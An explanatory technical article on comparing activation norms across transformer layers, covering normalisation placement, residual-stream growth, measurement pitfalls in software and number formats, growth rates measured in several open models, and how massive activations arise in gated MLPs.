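# Comparing activation magnitudes across the layers of a transformer

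## What an activation norm measures and what the next layer sees

Almost every large language model in current use is a transformer, a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a vector for every token position, which is a list of usually thousands of numbers. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations, and much research into how language models work consists of comparing them. For example, a researcher may want to know whether a concept shows up more strongly at layer 20 than at layer 6, which layer contributed most to an answer, or how large a change at a given layer must be to shift the model's behaviour.

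The size of an activation vector is usually measured by its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. In most current models, the norm of a token's vector rises with depth, but each layer rescales the vector to a standard length before using it. A value of 12 at layer 6 and a value of 12 at layer 20 are therefore in different units, and interpreting either requires knowing how the vector was produced and what the next part of the model does with it.

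### The residual stream

A layer has two blocks. The attention block carries information between positions by forming, for each token, a weighted mix of vectors computed from that token and the ones before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a larger set of numbers, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to them, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original width.

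Neither block overwrites the vector it started from. Each adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. It consists of the token's embedding (the vector that the model looks up for that token at the start) plus everything that earlier blocks have added. If e is the embedding and each u is the write of one block, meaning the vector that the block adds, then after n blocks

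h = e + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

An attention block's write is the sum of the writes from its parallel attention heads. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) count 64 blocks in Meta's Llama 2 7B, so the stream at the end of that model is the sum of 65 vectors, the token embedding and one write from each block.

Within a single run of the model, the residual stream is exactly the sum of its parts, which is all one needs to measure the stream and those parts. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as deeply linear, but a short note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, objects that it is merely additive. Adding a vector v at some layer does not simply shift the later streams by v, because every later block receives a different input and produces a different write. The objection is right, but it applies to interventions rather than to measurements within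 a single run.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Between the stream and each block sits a normalisation layer, and two kinds are common. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm, originally for the summed inputs to the neurons of a network. For a vector h with d coordinates, mean μ and variance σ² taken over those coordinates, current software computes

LayerNorm(h) = g ⊙ (h − μ1) / √(σ² + ε) + b

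where 1 is the vector of ones and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The layer first subtracts the mean from every coordinate, which is the centring step. It then divides by the scale factor √(σ² + ε), multiplies by the learned gain g and adds the learned bias b. The small constant ε keeps the division from failing on a vector with no variation in it. Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, gives the default in PyTorch, a standard software library, as 10⁻⁵.

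RMSNorm leaves out the centring and the bias:

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d + ε)

Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, on the hypothesis that LayerNorm works because of its rescaling alone. On English–German translation with a recurrent network, RMSNorm scored 22.4 and 23.7 on two test sets, compared with 22.6 and 23.6 for LayerNorm. It cut running time by 7 to 64 per cent across several models. The Llama models use RMSNorm.

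An RMSNorm layer's scale factor is the root mean square of the stream, which equals the stream's norm divided by √d. With d = 4,096 coordinates, √d is 64, so a stream of norm 640 has a scale factor of 10. LayerNorm's scale factor is related in the same way to the norm of the centred stream. In both cases, dividing by the scale factor gives a vector of length √d regardless of the input's length (ignoring ε), so the result lies on a sphere. The gain then stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. According to *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026), the shape stays a sphere only if all entries of the gain have the same absolute value.

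A normalised vector has length √d at every layer before the gain is applied, but afterwards its length varies with the direction of the stream and the layer's trained gain. Sun and colleagues legitimately leave the gain out of their formula, since the linear map that always follows normalisation can absorb it. However, two people who record "the normalised activation" with different software settings may be recording different numbers.

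Centring raises a smaller problem, because the raw norm of the stream includes a part that no block in a LayerNorm model receives. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) describes centring as a projection that removes this part, the component of h along the vector of ones. In practice this may hardly matter. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) reports that centring is redundant once a model is trained. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that a model trained without centring, and with a single number in place of the gain vector, performed identically to their LayerNorm baseline. For a given LayerNorm model, it is still easy to compute the norm before and after centring and see whether the two agree.

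### Pre-norm and post-norm

How much the norm of the stream can change from layer to layer depends on where the model's designers put the normalisation. Writing F for a block and Norm for either kind of normalisation layer, the two main designs are

post-norm: h_new = Norm(h + F(h))

pre-norm: h_new = h + F(Norm(h))

The original transformer and BERT, an early language model from Google, were post-norm. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) showed that in this design the expected gradients near the output are large at the start of training, so the learning rate has to begin very small and rise slowly. Without this warm-up, the paper's post-norm model scored 8.45 on a German–English translation task, compared with about 34 with it. Pre-norm models trained without the warm-up did about as well as the baselines. *The Transformer Cookbook*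 (2025) calls pre-norm the current standard.

A post-norm model normalises the stream itself after every addition, which returns it to a standard length, so any remaining differences in norm between layers come from the gains and biases. In a pre-norm model, each block receives a normalised copy of the stream, and the stream itself isn't normalised until a final layer just before the output matrix, which turns the final stream into scores for the next token. Until then, the stream tends to get longer, because a write at right angles to it increases its length, by Pythagoras, and only writes that point far enough backwards shorten it.

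Some models normalise a block's output as well as its input, a design called sandwich norm or peri-norm. The second normalisation fixes the length of the vector each block adds to the stream, up to the normalisation's gain, but the stream is still an unnormalised sum. The rest of this section is about pre-norm models unless noted otherwise.

### Why the length of the stream cancels

Multiply the stream by a positive number c and set ε to zero. The root mean square of ch is c times that of h, so

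RMSNorm(ch) = g ⊙ ch / (c · RMS(h)) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h) = RMSNorm(h)

For LayerNorm, the mean becomes cμ and the standard deviation cσ, so c cancels in the same way. Adding the same constant to every coordinate also has no effect, because centring removes it. A negative c reverses the sign of the normalised vector, because normalisation preserves direction and −h points the opposite way. Ba and colleagues list invariance to rescaling a single training case as a property of LayerNorm, and Zhang and Sennrich derive it for RMSNorm from the fact that the root mean square scales with its input.

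So a block in a pre-norm model receives the direction of the stream and almost no information about its length. The little it does receive comes from ε, and Riechers's algebra makes the size of this effect easy to compute. Before the gain, the output of LayerNorm has length √d / √(1 + ε/σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the stream's coordinates. If σ is 1, the default ε shortens the output by about five parts in a million. If σ is 0.01, the output is nearly 5 per cent short, and multiplying the stream by ten would noticeably change what the block receives. This is worth checking in the first layers of a model with small embeddings, but it is unlikely to matter in later layers.

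The cancellation also applies only when the whole vector at a position is scaled by the same factor. Doubling one write inside the sum, or one coordinate, changes the direction of the stream and therefore the input to every later block. The cancellation is also limited to pre-norm blocks. A post-norm block takes the stream without normalizing it first, so multiplying the stream by ten between two layers would make the next block's input ten times as long.

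### Why length still matters

Activation norms still matter in a pre-norm model. Each block normalises its input but adds its output to the unnormalised stream, where the lengths of the vectors affect the sum.

Take a stream with two coordinates, h = (3, 4), which has norm 5, and a second stream 10h = (30, 40), with norm 50. An RMSNorm layer without gain turns both into (0.85, 1.13). The block that follows receives the same input in the two cases and therefore produces the same write, say u = (1, 0). Added to h, the write gives (4, 4), a direction about 8.1 degrees away from the old one. Added to 10h it gives (31, 40), and the stream has turned by about 0.9 degrees. The next normalisation layer passes on (1, 1) in the first case and (0.87, 1.12) in the second, so from here on the two runs differ. (The example needs RMSNorm. In two dimensions, centring leaves only one line for vectors to lie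 on, and LayerNorm without gain or bias would turn every vector with two unequal coordinates into either (1, −1) or (−1, 1), ε aside.)

In general, if the write has a part u∥ along the stream and a part of length u⊥ across it, the angle θ through which the stream turns satisfies

tan θ = u⊥ / (‖h‖ + u∥)

provided that the denominator is positive. Here u∥ is 0.6 and u⊥ is 0.8, which gives 0.8/5.6 for the short stream and 0.8/50.6 for the long one. A write that points exactly along the stream makes it longer without turning it at all. So the norm of a write does not by itself settle how much the write changes what later blocks receive, though together with the norm of the stream it sets a ceiling: a write of length 1 can turn a stream of norm 5 by at most 11.5 degrees, and one of norm 50 by at most 1.1.

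*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) further argues that a late block must produce longer writes to turn a long stream as far as a short one. Because the block's input always has standard length, it can produce longer writes only through larger weights. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights used in almost all training, works against this. Normalisation also hides the stream's length at each token from the block. At best, the block can scale its writes to the typical stream length at its depth, so it will turn an unusually short stream too far and an unusually long one too little.

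The obvious remedy is to multiply each write by the current scale of the stream, so that how far it turns the stream no longer depends on the stream's length. Figliolia and Millidge tried this and found training highly unstable, because early on a block's output points largely along its input, and the resulting growth compounds from layer to layer. They then propose their own architecture and argue for it partly by claiming that late layers in ordinary models waste capacity. They acknowledge that small late writes may also reflect useful refinement of a prediction, though the geometry is the same under either interpretation.

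A later block receives each write divided by the scale factor of the whole stream at that point, so the effective size of the same vector u shrinks as the stream gets longer. Elhage and colleagues ran into this when they tried to split a model's computation into separate paths. One can merge everything in LayerNorm except the division into the neighbouring weights, because the rest is a fixed operation. They say the main drawback of the remaining division is that paths through different sets of layers are not easily comparable. The final normalisation layer also divides the last stream by its scale factor, which will matter for the logit lens, a method for reading predictions from intermediate layers.

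### Quantities that go by the name of activation magnitude

The literature uses at least five different numbers for the "size" or "strength" of an activation, and they relate differently to the normalisation layers. The last column of the table shows what would happen to each number if the stream entering a pre-norm MLP block were ten times as long but had the same direction.

| Quantity | Position relative to normalisation | Effect of a tenfold longer stream |
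|---|---|---|
| Norm of the stream | Before it; the next normalisation layer divides it out | Ten times larger |
| Norm of the block's write | After the block's input normalisation; joins the stream unnormalised | None |
| MLP neuron value | After the block's input normalisation, before the write | None |
| Projection of the stream on a fixed direction | Before it, if taken from the raw stream | Ten times larger |
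| Sparse-autoencoder feature value | Depends on where the autoencoder takes its input | Larger, if it reads the raw stream |

Normalisation has already removed the length of the stream from neuron values, but their scale is still partly arbitrary. In the gated MLP that Sun and colleagues describe for Llama, each neuron's value is the product of two numbers computed from the normalised input, and the block then multiplies that value by the neuron's output vector. Doubling the weights behind one of the two factors and halving the output vector would double the neuron's value without changing what the model computes. A neuron at 4 in one layer and a neuron at 2 in another are therefore comparable only after each value is multiplied by the norm of its neuron's output vector. The result is the size of a write, which again needs the stream norm beside it.

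A projection is the dot product of the stream with a unit vector, such as one that researchers associate with sentiment. It equals the norm of the stream times the cosine of the angle between the two. On the direction (1, 0), the streams h and 10h from the example have projections of 3 and 30, but the cosine is 0.6 for both. When a raw projection rises from layer to layer, the stream may have turned towards the direction or may only have grown. After normalisation and before the gain, the projection is √d times the cosine, so it no longer depends on the stream's norm.

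A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reconstruct activations from a small number of active learned directions. A feature value is the strength with which it uses one of those directions. The autoencoder can take its input from the stream, a block's write or the neurons, and its feature values reflect the scale of that input. On the raw stream, feature values behave much like projections, except that the autoencoder usually adds a learned bias before applying a threshold. Increasing the stream's norm without changing its direction therefore raises an active feature's value, though not in exact proportion, and can push an inactive feature over the threshold.

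## Measuring how norms change with depth

A model's norm profile is the typical norm of its residual stream plotted against layer number. It lets us compare activation sizes across layers relative to what is typical at each layer. In most pre-norm models the norm rises with depth, but the growth rate varies considerably between models, and in a few the norm falls over some of the layers. It is therefore safer to measure the profile of the model being studied than to assume another model's growth rate.

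### Recording the profile

Researchers can read the residual stream at three points in each layer: before the attention block, between attention and the MLP, and after the MLP. The reading after one layer's MLP is the same vector as the reading before the next layer's attention, so two people who both write "layer 20" may be using readings one layer apart. This hardly matters when the norm grows by 4 or 5 per cent a layer, but some published rates are above 30 per cent. The middle reading helps to show which of the two blocks increases the norm more.

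The next step is to run a few thousand tokens of ordinary text through the model, compute the norm for every token at every layer, and plot each layer's median against depth, with the norm on a logarithmic scale. Growth by a constant factor per layer then appears as a straight line, and an upward bend means the factor is increasing. On a linear scale, exponential growth looks flat for most of the model and then rises steeply near the end, which tempts people to look for a special cause in the last few layers. It is best to exclude padding tokens and the first position from the median, because the first token's norm can be hundreds of times that of the others.

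Growth per layer should be calculated for each token before averaging. If one token's norm goes from 10 to 20 in a layer while another's stays at 100, the growth factors are 2 and 1, and their geometric mean is 1.41. Dividing the average norm after the layer by the average before it gives 60/55, or 1.09, because the token with the larger norm dominates both averages. The growth rate over n layers can be calculated by taking the nth root of the total growth, which uses only the norms at the two ends, or by fitting a line to the logarithms of the norms, which also uses the layers in between. Either way, the rate holds only for a particular range of layers, which should be stated with it.

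The spread across tokens, for example the quartiles, shows how well one number describes a layer. This spread may well be small once the first position is excluded. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) found that norms concentrate in a thin shell, so residual streams differ from one another mainly in direction. The uncertainty in the growth rate is separate from this spread. Tokens from one passage resemble each other, so treating them as independent makes the estimated rate look more precise than it is. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) resamples whole text sequences to compute error bars, and the same method suits a norm profile.

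The recorded stream before a block plus the block's recorded write should equal the recorded stream after it, up to rounding. Checking this catches many mistakes. If the sum doesn't match, the software is reading one of the three vectors at the wrong point. This happens easily in models that normalise the output of the attention or MLP module before adding it to the stream, because the write is then the normalised vector rather than the module's direct output.

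### Recording errors

The most common error affects the last point on the curve. Libraries usually return a list of hidden states, one for each layer, and the last entry may have passed through the final normalisation layer. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, part of the documentation for the most widely used library, the last entry does not always match the final hidden state that the model returns separately, because some models normalise or otherwise process that separate state. Other code puts the normalised vector in the list. For example, a routine in PaddleNLP, a library built on Baidu's PaddlePaddle framework, stores the last layer's output, applies the normalisation layer, and then overwrites the stored entry with the result.

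In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a final stream of norm 640 has norm 64 after normalisation, before the gain is applied. If the normalised vector is plotted as the raw stream, the last layer would appear to reduce the norm by nine tenths. If the stream's norm was below 64, the same error would produce a jump. Conventions vary between models and between versions of a library, so it is worth testing the last entry in the library's list. If multiplying it by the output matrix reproduces the model's scores for the next token, it is already normalised. This test needs a model that does not transform those scores afterwards. It is more reliable to record the input to the final normalisation layer and ignore the library's list.

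TransformerLens, a library for interpretability research, can rewrite a model's weights on loading without changing its output. The GPT-2 XL measurements discussed below used these rewrites. One of them centres every vector that a block can write to the residual stream, so that its coordinates average zero. In a LayerNorm model, the normalisation layers would remove the mean anyway, but centring lowers the recorded norm of the stream. It reduces the squared norm by dμ², where d is the number of coordinates and μ is their mean before centring. With 768 coordinates, a mean of 0.5 and a centred norm of 50, the uncentred norm is 51.9. This difference of nearly 4 per cent is about as large as the norm's growth over one layer of GPT-2 XL.

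The other rewrite, known as folding, merges the learned gain of each normalisation layer into the weights that follow. This leaves the residual stream unchanged but changes the norms of those weights. It also changes any activation recorded just after normalisation, which now has length √d regardless of the gain.

Number formats can also distort a norm. The largest number that the 16-bit format float16 can hold is 65,504, just under 256 squared. Code that sums the squares in float16 therefore returns infinity for any stream longer than about 256, even if no single coordinate is large. Converting to 32 bits before squaring avoids this. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, covers a far wider range but keeps only about two to three significant digits, with a rounding error of up to 0.4 per cent in each coordinate. This is harmless for the norm of a stream, but it can matter for a write recovered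 by subtracting one stored stream from the next. If the write is 2 per cent as long as the stream, rounding alone can introduce an error of up to a fifth of the write's length.

### How much a write lengthens the stream

Let h be the stream and u the write that a block adds to it. Multiplying out the square gives

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·u + ‖u‖²

The growth therefore depends on the length of the write and its angle to the stream. For example, suppose a stream of norm 1 receives 48 writes of length 1. If each write is orthogonal to the current stream, the middle term is zero and each write adds 1 to the squared norm, so the final norm is √49 = 7. If each write points in the same direction as the stream, the lengths add and the final norm is 49.

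The norm does not grow exponentially in either case. By the last write, the growth factor has fallen to 1.010 in the orthogonal case and 1.021 in the aligned one, because a write of fixed length adds proportionally less as the stream gets longer. A straight line on a logarithmic plot means that the writes also lengthen with depth or point increasingly along the stream. Increasing alignment can sustain exponential growth only briefly, because a write cannot be more than fully aligned.

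Let r be the update ratio, meaning the norm of a write divided by the norm of the stream it joins, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. The growth factor g satisfies

g² = 1 + 2rc + r²

or, solved for the update ratio when the norm is growing,

r = √(c² + g² − 1) − c

Growth of 4.5 per cent requires an update ratio r of 0.045 if the write is fully aligned with the stream. If the cosine c between them is 0.3, the ratio is 0.13; at 0.1 it is 0.22, and for an orthogonal write it is 0.30. Writes that differ nearly sevenfold in length can therefore produce the same norm profile, so the profile alone does not determine their size. By the same formula, the norm falls only when c is below −r/2. A write 0.3 times as long as the stream shortens it only if the cosine is below −0.15. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction has a cosine very close to zero, so one would expect the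 norm to grow if blocks write without regard to the stream's length.

In GPT-2 XL, the writes to the residual stream are on average partly aligned with it. If they were uncorrelated with the stream, only the squared norms would add, and the norm would grow far less than it does in the model. Figliolia and Millidge likewise attribute norm growth to correlated writes, and their architecture removes the component of each layer's output that is parallel to its input.

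Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, provide good evidence that layers in newer models do related things to the same texts, but their result can't stand in for the missing cosine, c, in the formula. They used 10,000 text passages per model to measure how similar the layers of sixteen language models are to each other. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors even when their writes are unrelated, because each layer inherits almost everything from the one before, so they calculated how much similarity this alone would produce. Fifteen of the sixteen models had more, and they attribute the excess largely to correlated updates. However, their measure is centred kernel alignment, which compares how a set of texts is arranged at one layer with how the same texts are arranged at another. It ignores rotation, so two layers can score a perfect 1 while their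 writes are at right angles. It also subtracts the average over texts, so a constant vector that every layer adds to every text would lengthen the stream a great deal without affecting the score.

### Growth in GPT-2 XL and other early models

The first systematic measurements of norm profiles date from 2023. They cover OpenAI's GPT-2 models, distilgpt2 (a small distilled version of GPT-2), Meta's OPT family, and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and Pythia models. The measurements used a few dozen prompts, most of which GPT-4 had generated to resemble GPT-2's training text. The averages exclude the first position.

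In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the typical norm grows by a factor of about 1.045 per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, for a total factor of 4.9. The attention and MLP writes both grow at roughly this rate, although the attention writes drop off from about layer 30. In most of the other models, the typical norm also grows exponentially over long stretches of layers. In the two smallest, distilgpt2 and GPT-2 small, it grows faster than exponentially, so no single rate describes the growth.

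In some of EleutherAI's models, the norm decreases over part of the depth. This was surprising because the blocks of a pre-norm model receive no direct information about the stream's length, which should make it hard for them to produce the backward-pointing vectors that shorten it. A block could learn the usual scale factor at its depth and rely on that, but nobody has shown that these models do so. A few dozen prompts are also too few to establish much about how the decrease varies with the text.

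Every block receives an input of standard length, so input length can't explain why later blocks write longer vectors to the stream. Later blocks may simply have larger weights. Alternatively, the stream may carry some property that survives normalisation, such as the number of separate features in it, and blocks may write longer vectors as that property increases. To distinguish between these explanations, one can examine the weights directly and give every layer the same kind of random input.

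In GPT-2 XL, the norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of the matrices that turn a token's normalised vector into an attention head's output increases with depth at about the same rate as the real attention outputs. When the MLP blocks are given random vectors with mean 0 and variance 1, their outputs grow at the same rate as the real MLP outputs from layer 30 to layer 43. Both results favour larger weights as the explanation for the growth, but the gains of the normalisation layers had been folded into the weights, so part of the increase may come from those gains.

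However, the random inputs turned out to be poor substitutes for real ones. Adding up all the heads' outputs for a random vector gives a vector about five times as long as a real attention write, perhaps partly because the sum doesn't account for where the heads attend. In the MLP blocks, random vectors switch on about four times as many neurons as real residual streams do. No single weight matrix in the MLP blocks grows at the expected rate, but the share of neurons that switch on rises exponentially from about layer 5 to layer 20. The growth is therefore at least partly built into the blocks, though how the MLP weights produce it remains unclear.

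### Why a model might let its stream grow

The usual explanation for this growth is that overwriting is easier than deleting. To delete a vector v written by an early block, a later block has to write −v at exactly the right length. But the later block receives the stream only after normalisation, which divides v by a scale factor that isn't included in the block's input. The block can instead make old information fade by writing new information at a larger size. With growth of 4.5 per cent a layer, anything that no later block renews loses half its relative size in about sixteen layers.

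The stream at the first position offers modest support. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so for a fixed starting token the stream there is the same in every text, and a block can learn its norm. In GPT-2 XL, the norm at this position rises sharply in the early layers and falls towards the end, as it might if deletion becomes possible once the scale is predictable. However, the same pattern would follow from any other account in which the model treats the first position specially.

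How hard it is to delete v depends on how much norms vary between tokens. If a block assumes the typical norm for its depth, but a token's stream is 10 per cent longer, the block will remove 91 per cent of v and leave 9 per cent. If norms lie in a thin shell, as Guda found, then assuming the typical norm should delete nearly all of v for most tokens. An experiment in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) also suggests this. During training, the experiment gradually replaced the normalisation layers inside small models with multiplication by fixed, learned numbers that are the same for every token. The final validation loss was only 0.7 to 1.5 per cent above that of ordinary models, so these models performed almost as well without a separate scale factor for each token. The experiment is not a clean test of the deletion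 argument, since the models had between 1 and 30 million parameters and the training also pulled the norm of the last stream towards a common value.

A weaker explanation may be enough, namely that writes lengthen the stream by default and little prevents it. The final normalisation layer makes the loss (the error that training reduces) the same for the last stream h and any positive multiple of it. Kanavalau and colleagues prove that the gradient of the loss therefore has no component along h, so training puts no direct pressure on the last stream to become longer or shorter. Without the final normalisation layer there is such pressure, because once the correct token has the highest score, scaling up all the scores lowers the loss further. In their models without this layer, the scores grew rapidly until they added a penalty to keep the scale fixed.

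The proof covers only the last stream, but earlier in the model, a stream's length can affect training. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), large residual values matter mainly in the backward computation, when gradients pass from the output towards the input. A normalisation layer divides those gradients by its scale factor, so a long stream weakens the gradients that come back through the block. It is an open question whether models use this effect and whether it contributes to the steady growth across ordinary tokens.

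If the growth in norms depends on larger weights, weight decay should have worked against it. OPT and GPT-Neo trained with a weight decay of 0.1 and Pythia with 0.01, yet growing norms appear in models at both settings. Larger gains in the normalisation layers are one way to produce this growth without a penalty, since many training programs exempt the gains from weight decay. A larger gain increases the block's input, so the block outputs a longer vector. This weakens Figliolia and Millidge's argument that weight decay keeps late blocks from matching the length of the stream, at least for models trained with the exemption.

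### Three models measured in 2026

Dhor and Chen report norm growth for GPT-2 small, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base, using 128-token sequences of Wikipedia text. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows how many layers of growth at the per-layer factor would produce the total.

| Model | Layers in the model | Total growth over the analysed range | Growth per layer | Layers needed at that rate |
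|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 4.3 | 1.111 | 13.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 1.5 | 1.077 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36 | 4.4 | 1.326 | 5.3 |

The totals refer to an "analysed range" of layers, and the paper's main measurements come from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model. For GPT-2 small, the total and the per-layer rate cannot describe the same layers, because growth of 11.1 per cent in each of the twelve layers would multiply the norm by 3.5, which is less than the reported total. This would happen if the rate comes from the middle of the model and growth speeds up with depth, as the earlier measurements on GPT-2 small suggest. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the rate is too high for the total. A factor of 1.326 in each of 36 layers would multiply the norm by about 26,000, so that rate must describe a short stretch or a few unusual layers.

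Dhor and Chen also estimate the growth by fitting a linear model that predicts features of the next layer's stream from features of the current one, including the logarithm of the norm, and taking the fastest-growing component of the fit. The resulting factors are 1.137, 1.107 and 1.291, which they describe as within a few per cent of the measured ones. This is true of the factors, but the growth rates they imply are further off, at 13.7 per cent instead of 11.1 for GPT-2 small and 10.7 instead of 7.7 for Gemma-2-2B. Over twelve layers, the GPT-2 small estimate compounds to a factor of 4.7, compared with 3.5 for the measured rate. The fit confirms that the norm grows regularly from layer to layer in these models, but the measured norms are better for converting magnitudes between layers.

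### Profiles under other placements of normalisation

The discussion so far applies to models that don't rescale the residual stream until the end. A post-norm model such as BERT normalises the stream in every block, so the norm stays nearly constant with depth if every measurement is taken after a normalisation layer. Measurements taken just before normalisation, after the block has added its output, are a different quantity, and a plot that mixes the two shows a saw-tooth pattern.

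In a post-norm model, early writes shrink with depth even when the norm profile is flat, because every normalisation rescales the old content together with the new. If each write is as long as the stream and at right angles to it, the sum is √2 times as long as the stream, and normalising it multiplies everything already there by 1/√2. After twelve such blocks, an early write has 1/64 of its original length. In a pre-norm model it would keep its full length, but the stream would be 64 times as long. The relative size of the early write is the same in both designs, but the change is visible only in the pre-norm profile.

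Peri-norm, which *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists among the methods for containing growth, falls between these cases. If its output gains were equal across layers, every write would have about the same length. As in the stream with forty-eight unit writes, the norm would then grow roughly as the square root of depth if the writes were orthogonal, and in proportion to depth if they were aligned. Exponential growth over many layers would require gains that also increase exponentially.

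Google's Gemma 2 models normalise both the input and the output of each block, and Gemma-2-2B has by far the smallest total growth in the table. If all the writes to its residual stream were orthogonal to each other and to the embedding, and all had the same norm as the embedding, the stream's norm would grow by a factor of 1.7 between a quarter and three quarters of the model's depth, which is close to the reported 1.5. This agreement is suggestive at most, because only one of the three models normalises block outputs and the models differ in many other ways. Gahtan and colleagues report that removing the output normalisation in Gemma-style models "collapses the stream". They treat such effects as properties of trained models and do not claim that architecture fully explains them.

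OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises the output of each block but not its input, so each block receives the raw stream. As in Gemma 2, this controls the length of the vector each block adds to the stream. In a pre-norm model, normalising the input cancels almost all of the effect of the stream's length on the block. OLMo 2 has no such step at the input, so normalising a recorded stream would not reproduce what the block received.

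Another method on *LayerRoPE*'s list, LayerNorm Scaling, keeps the pre-norm layout but multiplies each block's normalised input by 1 in the first layer, 1/√2 in the second, 1/√3 in the third, and so on. If the writes shrink in proportion and are orthogonal to the stream, the squared norm grows only as the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. After 48 writes, a norm that started at 1 would be 2.3 instead of 7. This assumes that the trained weights don't grow to make up for the smaller inputs. Nothing in the design prevents that, which is one more reason to measure the profile instead of inferring it from the architecture.

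## Tokens and coordinates that distort the average

The growth rates in the previous section leave out the first position because including it can make the average reflect that one token more than the rest of the layer. Suppose a text has 100 positions, and the stream has norm 20,000 at the first and 50 at each of the other 99. The median norm is 50, but the mean is 249.5, about five times the norm at nearly every position, and the root mean square is about 2,001. The mean also depends on the text's length. With the same norms, it is about 70 over 1,000 positions and 2,045 over ten, so two people could measure the same layer of the same model and get means that differ by a factor of 29.

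The long vector distorts comparisons between layers more, because it usually appears at one layer and disappears at another. The table tracks the same 100 positions through an invented 32-layer model.

| Layer | Norm of the 99 ordinary tokens | Norm of the first token | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 30 | 20,000 | 229.7 | 30 |
| 20 | 50 | 20,000 | 249.5 | 50 |
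| 30 | 80 | 20,000 | 279.2 | 80 |
| 32 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The norms of ordinary tokens grow all the way through the network, but a single token makes the mean follow a different pattern. The mean jumps more than elevenfold, rises by only 22 per cent between layers 10 and 30 while the ordinary norms more than double, and then falls by two thirds at the end.

### The rise, plateau and fall of massive activations

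Many real models have a token like this. Sun, Chen and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). They call a coordinate at a given position massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in that layer. In one layer of Llama 2 7B, the four largest magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median was 0.2. In this model, massive values occur in only two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The ratio of the first value to the second is 1.69 and that of the third to the fourth is 1.68, as expected if two tokens carry the same pattern at different sizes. If the two largest values belong to one token, its norm is at least 3,044. Judging by the median, an ordinary token in that layer has a norm of roughly 20.

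Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced these values from block to block in March 2026. One or two early blocks write them into the stream. The blocks that follow add values typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller to the same coordinates, so the early values stay nearly constant until one or more blocks near the end cancel them by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In the table, odd-numbered blocks are attention and even-numbered blocks are MLPs, so block 14 is the MLP of layer 7.

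| Model | Blocks in the model | Blocks that inject | Blocks that cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Late blocks can remove massive activations because they vary little from text to text. In Llama 2 7B, the largest averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141. A late block that always subtracted the average would typically leave about 5 per cent of the original value.

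### How a gated MLP produces them

Let x be the normalised input to the MLP, with length √d. A gated MLP computes

MLP(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

The function SiLU returns almost nothing for very negative inputs and almost exactly its input for large positive ones. For tokens that develop massive activations, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that it leaves the vector W_gate x nearly unchanged. Each neuron's value is then the product of two numbers that are both linear in x, which makes it quadratic in x. The matrix W_down adds up the neurons, so coordinate k of the write is also quadratic:

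write_k ≈ xᵀ S_k x

Here S_k is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights. In the coordinates that carry massive activations, S_k has one eigenvalue λ_k that is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If s is the unit eigenvector that goes with it and θ is the angle between s and x, this leaves

write_k ≈ λ_k (s·x)² = λ_k d cos² θ

With d = 4,096, a token whose cosine with s is 0.5 receives 1,024 λ_k, while one whose cosine is 0.05 receives about 10 λ_k. Ten times the alignment makes the write a hundred times larger, which is why so few tokens are affected. The direction s is nearly the same for all the affected coordinates, so they grow together in ratios set by their eigenvalues. This explains why the ratio is 1.7 at both tokens in Llama 2 7B.

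The first token aligns with s because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and training can shape that map to turn the token towards s. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98 per cent of the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first, but rarely did so elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks are in a similar situation because several early attention heads make them attend mostly to themselves.

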